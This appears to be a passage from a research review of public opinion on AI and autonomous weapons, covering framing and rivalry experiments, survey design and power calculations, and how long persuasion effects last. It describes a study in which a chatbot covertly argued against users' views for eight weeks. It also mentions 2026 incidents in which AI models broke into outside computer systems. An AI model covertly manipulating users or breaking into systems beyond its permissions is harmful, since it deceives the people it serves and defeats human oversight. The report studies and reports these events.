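Ordinary people may not think about the issue in terms of dignity. In the sample of 1,037, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two drone deaths, although 41% considered it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing. A survey that asks only about "dignity" could miss moral objections that people express in other words.

### The same test in four countries

Experiments that use terrorists as the enemy may exaggerate support for autonomous weapons, for the reason Millar and Moon give. Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann tested this in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China for *Mind over Metal* (2026). They varied both the information about targeting risk and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

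Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* found that information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, while the type of enemy had no significant effect. Support was highest in China. The findings make it less likely that the earlier American result came from using Boko Haram as the enemy, or from something peculiar to Americans. They don't fully answer Millar and Moon, because an aggressive state may make people as angry as a terrorist group does. A question that involves no enemy, such as whether to develop the weapons, would be a stronger test.

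The Chinese result also shows why a single international ranking can mislead. In the 2018 Ipsos survey, which gave no scenario, support for the weapons was slightly higher in Brazil (36%) than in China (32%).

### When other countries build them first

Two well-known polls suggest that competition between countries raises support by about 15 points.

| Poll | Question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
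| Brookings, 2018 | Develop AI for warfare | 30% | 39% |
| Brookings, 2018 | The same, if adversaries already are | 45% | 25% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Gallup, 2025 | The same, if other nations do so first | 53% | 32% |

Neither poll appears to have been a randomized experiment. Brookings, a think tank, surveyed 2,000 adult internet users and lists the two questions one after the other in a single questionnaire. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* likewise describes no random assignment in the Gallup poll. If the same people answered both questions, they could see what had changed. Some may have guessed that the change was supposed to matter, and others may have repeated their first answer to seem consistent. The polls can't show which tendency was stronger, so the true effect could be larger or smaller than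 15 points.

The questions also differed in scope. "AI for warfare" could include software that analyzes satellite images or schedules repairs, and most military uses of AI do not involve a machine deciding whom to kill. The Axios headline *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) names China, but Gallup's published summary refers only to other nations. Naming China in the question could easily have produced a different result.

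A later experiment, *AI on the Battlefield?* (2025), provides better evidence. It surveyed 2,500 Americans and found that people became more supportive of autonomous weapons when they read that rivals or allies were already developing them. The paper attributes this to concerns about security. But fear alone can't easily explain the result for allies, whose weapons are not much of a threat. People may also dislike falling behind, or assume the weapons are acceptable if friendly countries are building them.

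News of foreign competition did not change support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. This is perhaps the paper's most useful finding for people who work on treaties. A person can want their country to have a weapon as long as other countries do, and still prefer that no country had it. A poll only about developing the weapon would not measure that second preference.

"Developing" a weapon can mean only researching it or also deploying it. Morning Consult's February 2026 poll offered these as separate options. It found that 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, 49% wanted it to research them without deploying them, and 13% opposed even research. Some of the 53% in Gallup's poll who supported development in response to other nations may therefore have wanted research or a deterrent rather than machines making decisions in battle.

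### Which objections information can answer

People who oppose autonomous weapons equally strongly may differ in whether better test results would change their minds. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) try to predict whose minds would change by asking whether a person holds the view as a moral conviction, and whether the person is concerned with the weapon's inherent characteristics or with the outcomes of using it.

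Together these give four categories, which the table illustrates with invented objections. The category names come from an earlier draft, Horowitz and Maxey's *Morally Opposed?* (2020). They fit these categories only roughly because that draft divided people by their concerns about morality and effectiveness.

| | Concerned with what the weapon is | Concerned with what it does |
|---|---|---|
| Moral conviction | "A machine should never decide to kill a person." (moral instinct) | "It would kill too many civilians." (moral outcome) |
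| No moral conviction | "I just don't trust robots." (technology skeptic) | "It wouldn't work well enough to be worth the money." (operational outcome) |

Horowitz and Maxey tested the framework in two rounds of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans. They found that moral conviction was common, that people opposed the weapons for different reasons, and that some opinions depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. This helps settle the argument between Carpenter and Horowitz, because it means an opinion can be both moral and open to new evidence. But sorting people into categories does not by itself prove that some opinions last longer than others. The most direct test would be to classify people, give a randomly chosen group evidence that the weapons spare civilians, and interview everyone again months later.

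Information can best answer objections about outcomes. If someone opposes autonomous weapons because they expect more civilian deaths, reliable evidence of fewer deaths removes the reason for their opposition. Likewise, people who support the weapons because they expect precision would probably turn against them after a well-publicized massacre, though researchers have mostly tested evidence that favors the weapons. General knowledge of AI is probably not enough to change opinions, since Horowitz and colleagues found no significant relationship between familiarity with AI and support for autonomous weapons.

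The objection that a machine should never decide to kill does not depend on how well the machine performs, so facts can't refute it and can only give people something else to weigh against it. In the drone experiment, even people with strong concerns about dignity became more willing to choose the autonomous drone when it was safer. They may have kept the principle but felt that saving civilians mattered more in that village. News about rivals probably also works by giving people a competing concern, since a foreign weapons program does not make killing by machine more humane.

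A new law could make commanders liable for what autonomous weapons do, and a survey could tell respondents about it. This would settle the concern about responsibility for people who want someone to punish, but not for those who think it is unfair to blame commanders for decisions they didn't make or foresee.

The reasons people give for opposing autonomous weapons are an imperfect guide to what would change their minds. *Algorithmic Aversion?* cites the 2020 Ipsos survey, in which 66% of opponents said that the weapons would cross a moral line, 53% that they would be unaccountable and 42% that they might malfunction. Information about errors had by far the largest effect in the experiment, even though malfunction was the least common of these three reasons in the survey. However, the survey and the experiment used different samples and questions, and people may see a machine killing civilians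 by mistake as part of crossing a moral line.

A survey can separate these objections by asking opponents whether they would still object if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than human-operated ones, and supporters whether they would still approve if they killed more. Both groups should also be able to choose neither weapon. Respondents would still be predicting their own reactions to war, which people do badly, as Zaller's examples from Iraq and Saudi Arabia show.

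## Comparing general-purpose AI with specific weapons

No published experiment seems to have tested whether telling people that a rival country is building a technology changes their opinion of autonomous weapons more or less than their opinion of general-purpose AI. The closest evidence comes from surveys about several uses of AI, which suggest that people who expect AI to benefit society also tend to accept military uses of it. This is only a correlation, so a message that changes opinions of general-purpose AI may not change opinions of autonomous weapons, or vice versa.

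### Why the same frame might work differently

A survey question about autonomous weapons already implies a use, a victim and usually an enemy. When the question is about general-purpose AI, respondents have to imagine a use themselves, and they imagine different ones.

A frame can change what people think they are judging. Someone who was picturing a chatbot may start picturing military drones after reading that China is racing to build AI. Their answer could change even if their opinions of chatbots and drones stayed the same. Such a change is less likely when the question names a weapon.

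Zaller's model predicts that people's opinions change more easily on subjects they have thought about less, and many people have probably thought less about autonomous weapons than about general-purpose AI. However, someone morally convinced that machines should never kill may reject any new argument for the weapons, so the model doesn't settle which opinion should change more.

People may also have heard the argument about one technology but not the other. In a 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned Americans to rate either China's AI research or their own country's against that of other industrialized countries. Of those asked about China, 53% rated its research above average or best in the world, compared with 46% of those asked about the United States. For many people, then, news of Chinese competition in AI would have been only a reminder. The survey didn't measure what people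 knew about Chinese autonomous weapons.

### Judging weapons by category

People also judge weapons by type, independently of what a particular attack would do. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) asked 1,046 American adults in January 2023 to imagine US strikes on a Chinese or Russian weapons factory during a conflict with Japan. Each person compared ten pairs of strikes, which varied randomly in weapon, chance of success (65% or 95%) and number of people killed ("some", "many" or "a massive amount").

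Casualties affected support most, but the type of weapon mattered even when casualties and effectiveness were the same. People liked cyberattacks best, followed by conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and finally nuclear weapons. When a nuclear strike had a better chance of success than a non-nuclear one, 76% still chose the non-nuclear strike.

Expected deaths may still explain some of this preference. The survey described casualties in words rather than numbers, so people may have imagined more deaths from a nuclear weapon that killed "a massive amount" of people than from a cyberattack described the same way. Allison and colleagues used words partly because nobody knows exact casualties in advance, but numbers would have held the expected harm more constant.

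None of the six weapons was autonomous, so applying the result to autonomous weapons is a guess. Cyberattacks were popular, which suggests that people don't automatically dislike a new kind of weapon. In the drone experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues, many people accepted an autonomous weapon once they read that it was safer, so any dislike of autonomous weapons is not absolute.

*What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, the researchers' own summary for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, lists controllability, civilian harm, escalation and moral legitimacy among the things that weapon types bring to mind. People also worry about control of advanced AI, so a warning about losing control could work for both technologies, but a warning about civilian deaths fits a weapon much better than a chatbot.

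### Six military uses in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the best evidence on how opinions of AI relate to opinions of its military uses. In early 2026, Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people online in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The table gives average ratings from three of the countries.

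| Use of AI | UK | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzing satellite images to find enemy supply routes | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.19 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.10 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.91 | 5.14 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 5.04 |
| Suggesting ways to attack during combat | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.93 |
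| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.65 |

The last use got the lowest rating in all nine countries, but its average fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the UK. These ratings look more favorable than the results of polls in which most people opposed autonomous weapons. One likely reason is that the question described a "defence system" that attacks enemy units on a battlefield, which sounds more acceptable than a machine that chooses whom to kill.

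The averages also leave out people who gave no rating, including a third of French respondents for the last use. Those who rated none of the six uses tended to oppose lethal autonomy more and see fewer benefits in AI, so the averages probably make the public look somewhat more favorable than it is.

People also answered differently about a general principle than about a specific system. British respondents' average agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control was 6.13 out of 7. Yet their average rating for the system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was 3.89, though most ratings would have been near 1 if they had applied the principle strictly. Some people may not have connected the two questions, or may have considered a defensive system an exception.

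### Which attitudes predict support

Jungherr and colleagues then estimated how well each of several attitudes predicted support for military AI, controlling for the other attitudes and for age, gender and education. The next table shows the difference in support, in points on the seven-point scale, between people one standard deviation apart on each attitude.

| Attitude | All six uses | Fully autonomous lethal force |
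|---|---|---|
| Sees AI as beneficial to society | +0.63 | +0.74 |
| Sees military force as legitimate | +0.23 | +0.13 |
| Sees AI as risky to society | +0.13 | +0.19 |
| Opposes lethal autonomy on principle | −0.02 | −0.17 |

Seeing AI as beneficial was the strongest predictor of support, even for the fully autonomous system. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy barely predicted support for the six uses taken together, which makes sense because most of them leave the decision to kill with a human or don't involve killing. It was clearly associated with lower support for the fully autonomous system, but much less strongly than perceived benefits were with higher support. The researchers had not planned this second analysis, and they expect principled opposition to be more strongly related to support for an offensive weapon.

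They conclude that people treat military AI largely as an extension of AI in general, and suggest that everyday experience with products such as smart toasters may matter more than fear of killer robots. But their model includes people's beliefs about AI's benefits, not how much they use AI. In the American surveys by Horowitz and colleagues, familiarity with AI did not significantly predict support for autonomous weapons.

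The questions about benefits may also have made respondents think of defense. One asked whether AI would help governments manage crises, and another whether it would help humanity deal with existential threats. Someone thinking of war when answering these would be more favorable to military AI. A list of benefits limited to medicine and education would better show whether people who like civilian AI also tend to accept military AI.

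The survey also cannot show what causes what. Expecting AI to be useful might lead people to accept military AI, or supporters of a strong military might come to see AI as useful because it strengthens the armed forces. Trust in technology could also cause both opinions. Researchers could test the first possibility by giving a random half of respondents a text about AI in medicine and then asking everyone about autonomous weapons.

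### Why worry about AI went with more support

Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw AI as risky to oppose military AI, but these people were slightly more supportive. One explanation they offer is the security dilemma, in which countries feel forced to arm themselves because they expect others to do so. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may want their own military to have it before an enemy does. Another explanation is that people who rate AI as risky consider it important, or know more about it, and so see large benefits as well.

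The survey found little evidence that people who felt threatened by other countries were the most supportive, as they should have been if the security dilemma were the main explanation. Support for military AI was higher among people with more confidence in the international order. People who trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly were also more favorable to the fully autonomous system. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of the six uses, but the relationship was weak. Trust in China made no clear difference in any of the nine countries, including Taiwan.

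Acquiescence may partly explain this, because people rated AI's risks and its military uses on similar scales. Anyone who tends to choose high numbers would appear to see more risk and to support military uses more. Ipsos removed people who gave the same answer throughout a set of questions if they were also very fast or had ignored reversed wording, but this would not exclude people with a milder tendency to agree. Using equal numbers of statements for and against AI would reduce the problem.

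An experiment could test more directly whether the security dilemma explains the result. If it does, reading that a rival is building military AI should raise support most among people who already think AI is dangerous.

### The rivalry frame in each case

Experiments on the rivalry frame have so far focused on military AI. For general-purpose AI, the nearest is one that Zhang and Dafoe ran as part of their 2018 survey. All 2,000 respondents first read that the United States and China were beginning an "AI arms race" and spending billions on systems for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and other uses. About a quarter read nothing more. The others read one of three further texts:

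- The nationalist text argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, and quoted a leaked memo comparing China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risk text warned that the race could cause a catastrophic accident, and quoted Elon Musk on a third world war.
- The common-humanity text gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on both the dangers of AI and its potential for good.

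Respondents then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, and whether they agreed that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race. Each statement mentioned a drawback.

| Further text | Agree with investing more | Agree with cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 46% |
| War risk | 46% | 50% |
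| Common humanity | 50% | 51% |

Only the war-risk text had a significant effect, and only on support for investing. Zhang and Dafoe describe this as a 27% decrease, but in their tables agreement fell by just 3 percentage points and disagreement rose by 6, from 14% to 20%.

By contrast, *AI on the Battlefield?* found that people became more supportive of autonomous weapons when they read that other countries were already developing them. The two results don't establish that rivalry affects opinion on weapons but not on AI, because Zhang and Dafoe's control group had also read about the arms race, and both statements mentioned China. Their experiment measured the effect of adding an argument for competing to a survey that already stressed rivalry, so it could not have detected even a large effect of rivalry itself.

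The statement about investing also concerned military AI, so the experiment provides little evidence about public opinion on AI in medicine, offices or schools. These studies don't show whether competition with China makes Americans more willing to develop general-purpose AI.

In both experiments, wanting to compete did not necessarily stop people from wanting to cooperate. Answers to Zhang and Dafoe's two statements were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.05).

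Politicians also use rivalry between countries to argue for different policies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American policymakers cite competition with China as a reason to regulate AI lightly. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wants the United States to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". For weapons, researchers have usually tested rivalry as a reason to build them. Someone could accept rivalry as a reason to build a technology but not as a reason to regulate it lightly, so a fair comparison has to give people the same fact about rivalry and ask them for the same decision.

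### Studies that compare several uses

What AI is used for seems to have a limited effect on which kinds of regulation people prefer. In the seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, the preference for safety over innovation was about equally strong for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. People preferred international to national rules for all three uses, most strongly for warfare. They preferred rules written by governments to rules written by companies for policing and warfare, but had no clear preference for the workplace.

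These results suggest that a message about safety could appeal to people whether it concerns office software or weapons. But the experiment varied the proposals, not the arguments for them. Respondents also read balanced descriptions first, which may have made their answers about the three uses more alike.

People who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly in this experiment, but in the nine-country survey they were slightly more supportive of military AI. These findings are compatible because someone can want the military to use AI and also want strict rules for it.

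*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026), a registered trial planned for May 2026, would compare two specific uses of AI more directly. It would ask 1,500 Americans about either autonomous weapons or AI judges, acting either alone or under human oversight. Participants would say how much better than humans the AI had to be before they accepted it, from 1% to 100%, or "never". They could also raise or lower a $100 donation to a group that campaigns against the technology by giving up some of their own bonus payment.

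Chan and Kurtis do not appear to have published results yet. Their trial could show whether the same promised improvement wins more support for AI in judging than in weapons, though people may value a 10% improvement in military success less than a 10% improvement in public safety. The trial includes neither general-purpose AI nor a rivalry frame, so it can't answer the main question here.

### An experiment with four groups

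A direct test would randomly assign half the sample to read that general-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, such as writing, research and planning. The other half would read that autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Half of each group, chosen at random, would also read a sentence about rivalry: "China is already developing this technology." Everyone would then answer the same question, "Do you support or oppose the United States developing this technology?", with a "not sure" option.

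The result of interest is the difference between the two framing effects. Suppose the experiment had 500 people per group and produced these invented results:

| Technology | Support without the rivalry sentence | Support with it | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI | 46% | 50% | +4 points |
| Autonomous weapon | 38% | 48% | +10 points |

Each framing effect has a margin of error of about ±6 points, so the effect for the weapon is statistically significant and the one for AI is not. But the two effects differ by only 6 points, and the margin of error on that difference is about ±9, so it would be a mistake to report that rivalry changes opinion on weapons but not on AI. The margin on the difference is wider because it combines chance error from all four groups (1.96 × √(4 × 0.25/500), or 8.8 points).

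A study would need about 3,140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point difference between the effects (4 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.05²).

| People per group | Total | 95% margin on the difference between effects | Smallest true difference detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2,000 | ±8.8 points | 12.5 points |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | ±6.2 points | 8.9 points |
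| 2,000 | 8,000 | ±4.4 points | 6.3 points |
| 3,140 | 12,560 | ±3.5 points | 5.0 points |

Asking each person about both technologies would be much cheaper. One group would read the rivalry sentence with both questions, and the other would answer both without it. If people's two answers correlated at 0.5, about 3,140 people in total would be enough to detect the same 5-point difference. But people may try to make their answers consistent, or exaggerate the contrast between the two technologies. Randomizing the question order would let the researcher check whether the first answers alone show a similar pattern, although with less precision.

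Even if the effects clearly differed, the cause would be uncertain, because the technologies differ in at least two ways. General-purpose AI is broad and mostly civilian, while the weapons are specific and lethal. Adding groups that read about AI for diagnosing disease (specific but civilian) and AI for the armed forces (broad but military) would help separate the effect of breadth from that of military use. The researcher should also ask people afterward what they had pictured. If those who read the sentence about China were more likely to picture weapons when asked about general-purpose AI, the sentence had changed what they were judging.

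The researcher also needs to decide in advance how to compare the effects. If the rivalry sentence doubled the odds of support for both technologies, support that started at 50% would rise to 67%, but support that started at 10% would rise only to 18%. The effects would be equal in odds but differ by 9 percentage points. Percentage points are better for predicting how many people would change their answer, while odds help show whether the gap comes only from different starting levels.

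## Judging whether a measured change will last

In most of the experiments on AI opinion, people answered questions minutes after reading a text. The text was then still fresh, nobody had contradicted it, and people may have suspected which answer the researcher hoped for. In Zaller's model, a reader's chance of giving a worried answer can rise from 25% to 40% and then drift back toward 25% without her rejecting anything she read, because other considerations later come to mind first.

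### Decay

Researchers can detect decay by interviewing the same people again weeks later, without showing them the text a second time. If the effect is fading, the gap between the groups will have shrunk.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured opinion again after five to ten months, a much longer wait than in most studies. Participants discussed a British policy issue with either an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes. Immediately afterward, the AI conversations had moved opinion by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated. At the follow-up, 1.9 points remained. The effect of the human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, a remainder that could easily be due to chance.

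More of the effect remains over shorter periods. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced account. The praise improved opinions of social media by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. Both estimates are imprecise, so the true decline could be much larger or close to zero.

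Some effects may not fade for a while. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short discussions with a chatbot changed people's moral judgments, and that the changes were slightly larger two weeks later. The paper suggests this happened because AI can tailor its arguments unusually well. Tailoring can't be the whole explanation, since most of the AI's effect in the British experiments disappeared. Two weeks may be too soon to see much decay.

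In all these studies, AI persuaded people about subjects other than AI. The best follow-up on opinions about AI itself comes from Battiston and colleagues, who found no detectable difference in policy preferences about two months after people read a politician's statement on AI and jobs. A small effect could still have lasted. If half of a 5-point effect fades, detecting the rest takes about 6,270 people per group, four times as many as detecting the original effect. Researchers studying lasting effects have to recruit enough people to detect the smaller effect, plus extra to make up for those who drop out before the follow-up.

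### Competing messages

Outside a survey, people who hear a warning about AI soon hear opposing arguments too. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that competition between frames changes their effects without eliminating them, and that the quality of an argument matters more than how often people hear it.

Their later article, *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), varied the timing of opposing messages. The messages canceled out when people received them together. When days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who thought carefully about each message held on to their first opinion and gave more weight to the earlier one.

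Two articles about AI, one alarming and one reassuring, could therefore leave most readers worried or reassured, depending on which they read last. An experiment that shows both at once can't detect this. A better design gives one group both articles together, another the alarming article first and the reassuring one two weeks later, and a third the reverse order. If the alarming article's effect disappears when people read both together, or depends on the order when they read them two weeks apart, a poll taken after a week of alarming news is a poor guide to opinion a month later.

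Adding facts to a warning may not make its effect last. In *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions About Emergent Technologies* (2011), Druckman and Toby Bolsen tested messages about carbon nanotubes and genetically modified food. Facts influenced opinions no more than people's values did, and arguments that cited facts were hardly more persuasive than those that didn't. Once people had a clear opinion, they interpreted new facts to fit it. AI may differ because people can check some claims about chatbots by using one.

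### Prior exposure

An argument has less effect on people who have already heard it. At the Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied, the attendees most familiar with the case for AI risk changed their estimates least. The account of the Hugging Face incident in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) may have been persuasive partly because it was news to most participants.

A successful message can look like a failure once its argument has reached the control group. Suppose that in 2024 an article raises the share of worried people from 40% in the control group to 55%. By 2026 the argument is widely known, and the same article raises the share from 54% to 56%. The effect has fallen from 15 points to 2 because the control group is already more worried, so researchers should look at the control group's level of worry as well as the effect. A more direct check is to report the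 effect separately for people who said beforehand that they had heard the argument.

No control group in a study of AI opinion is completely new to the subject. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that a notable share of people mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey* when Pew asked them about AI in their own words. She couldn't recall a similar film about smartphones. Warnings about rogue machines therefore build on a familiar story, while a warning about a threat such as AI-designed viruses may be new to many people.

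### Respondents guessing the purpose

People who work out what a study is testing may give the answer they think the researcher wants. The risk seems greatest when they answer the same question just before and just after reading a text. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the news* used this design, asking people to rate their concern about AI from 0 to 10 before and after they saw a media item.

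A researcher can check for this problem by varying how obvious the study's purpose is. Some participants could answer the first question a week earlier, or find it among questions on other subjects, while others are told what the study expects. If the effect grows as the purpose becomes more obvious, some of it is probably compliance. Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson ran this kind of test in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019), repeating five experiments with more than 12,000 people. Telling participants what the researchers expected did not change the results, and even paying them to give the expected answer did not do so consistently. These findings don't rule out the problem in a small study whose participants have just met the speaker, as at Harvard.

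Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as attempts to please researchers. This is a good argument about the 1.9 points that remained, but the other 11 points could have disappeared either because participants forgot the arguments or because they had first answered out of politeness.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez and colleagues ran the clearest test of how much survey experiments exaggerate influence in ordinary life. They built a chatbot service similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into groups for the next eight weeks.

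One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally in conversation. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind about the policy.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
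|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude to basic income | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical length of the sentences naming the policy | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| When people answered | At the end of the eight weeks | Right after the conversation |

Many people in the group never saw the covert message, whereas almost everyone in a survey experiment would have. After five weeks, only a third had seen it, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40% never saw basic income mentioned.

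Poor delivery explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert argument moved the people who received it by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is a weaker argument than several minutes of conversation on the subject.

Timing probably contributed too. People answered immediately after the open conversation, but some had last seen the covert argument weeks earlier. The estimated effect of receiving the covert argument was 0.14 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening for it in the final 24 hours, and 0.087 among those with an opening in the final week. A fading effect would produce this pattern, although people who discuss money the day before a survey may differ from everyone else. Some of the open conversation's 21-point effect would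 presumably have faded too, so its lasting effect may be less than 21 times that of the covert argument.

The figures themselves don't apply to opinion on AI. The researchers chose basic income because few people have firm views on it and politicians from both parties have backed similar ideas. They expect smaller effects on more polarized issues, and AI had started to become one by 2026. But messages about AI reach far more people. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 76% of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI.

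The effect on readers still has to be multiplied by the share of the public reached. If an article makes an additional 10% of its readers worried about AI and 20% of the public reads it, worry in the whole population rises by about 2 percentage points at first, and the rise is smaller after a month. A covert campaign can also put people off its source, which an experiment with a one-off text would not reveal. Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it.

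### Opinion after ChatGPT and the 2026 incidents

Real events can move opinion for longer than a text does, partly because the news keeps covering them. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. By the summer of 2023 it was 52%, and it has stayed within about two points of that since. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* found a similar change in Switzerland, where people surveyed in mid-2023 were less accepting of AI than a different sample had been in early 2022.

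Neither comparison can show which event was responsible. ChatGPT spread to millions of people in those months, and the open letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction risk appeared in spring 2023.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, has a survey series that extends to the 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into outside computer systems. The nonprofit asks roughly 300 Americans on Prolific to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and counts those who mention AI, robots or computers.

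| Survey | Named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Summer 2026 | 34% |

The open-ended question is a strength because it doesn't suggest AI as an answer. But respondents can list AI as a possible cause of extinction without worrying about it, and Prolific users probably follow technology more closely than most people. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* calls its method rough and suggests that the latest rise may be due to faster progress in AI and the "rogue AI summer".

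Other questions show no comparable jump. The share saying that AI was developing too fast was almost the same in Pew's poll, several months before the incidents, as in AP-NORC's October poll after them. However, the two polls offered different answer options, which could hide a modest change.

### Separating an event from a trend

To attribute a change to an event, a researcher needs to estimate what would have happened without the event. In the extinction series, the share naming AI rose by 9 points in the 20 months before December 2025. At that pace, it would have reached about 28% by the summer of 2026. The actual figure was 6 points higher, but with 300 people per survey, the margin of error on that excess is about ±9 points. The rise from 24% to 34% is larger than chance would explain, but the series can't show that the incidents caused any of it.

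Questions that the event should not affect are also useful. Between the two surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, while the share expecting AI to harm the country fell by an insignificant 2. Whatever turned people against data centers, it wasn't a general souring on AI. (The interviews ended on July 19, before companies disclosed most of the summer's incidents.)

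Re-interviewing the same people makes the estimate more precise and rules out a different mix of respondents as the cause of the change. When Annenberg compared its two full samples, the 95% range for the rise in opposition was 7 to 17 points. Among the 1,241 people who answered both times, the range was 9 to 16 points.

When an event happens in the middle of a survey, researchers can compare people interviewed just before it with people interviewed just after, which leaves little time for anything else to change. Annenberg conducted its summer interviews in two batches of about 650 people, one in late June and one in July. If a major incident had occurred in the week between them, comparing the batches would have measured its immediate effect to within about 7 points. A third batch in September could then have shown whether the effect lasted.

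### From answers to votes

A lasting change of opinion may still have no effect on what people do. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, most people who said they would sign a petition on AI never did, and those who did sign had different preferences. In the control group, 17% chose the petition to protect workers from AI and 16% chose the balanced one. Among people across the whole sample who signed a petition, 36% signed the one to protect workers and 52% signed the balanced one.

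Behavior can revert just as opinions do. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, but had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

How much an opinion affects elections depends on how much weight people give the issue. Only 6% of the voters in The Argument's poll put AI among their top two issues, and Lenz found that voters often adopt their party's position on an issue without basing their vote on it. Most voters can therefore tell a pollster that they oppose building superintelligent AI even if very few of them would switch candidates over it.

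The November 2026 midterms mostly support this. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). But Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes except in some local races and ballot measures. A plausible reason for the exceptions is that local voters can stop a nearby data center, whereas people voting for Congress have to weigh AI alongside every other issue.

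Transformer also reports that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did badly and groups that favor safety rules did well. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, so a group's record depended heavily on which candidates it had backed and does not show how well its messages worked.

### A checklist for a reported shift

- Did the pollster use the same question, the same answer options and the same kind of sample both times?
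- Is the change larger than the margin of error on the difference between the polls?
- Do several earlier polls exist, and is the change larger than their trend would predict?
- How long after the message or event did people answer, and has anyone interviewed them again?
- Had they also heard the other side?
- How many already knew the message, and how many people outside the survey will ever meet it?
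- Could respondents tell which answer the researcher was hoping for?
- Has anything changed besides the answers, such as how important people consider the issue, what they sign or how they vote?
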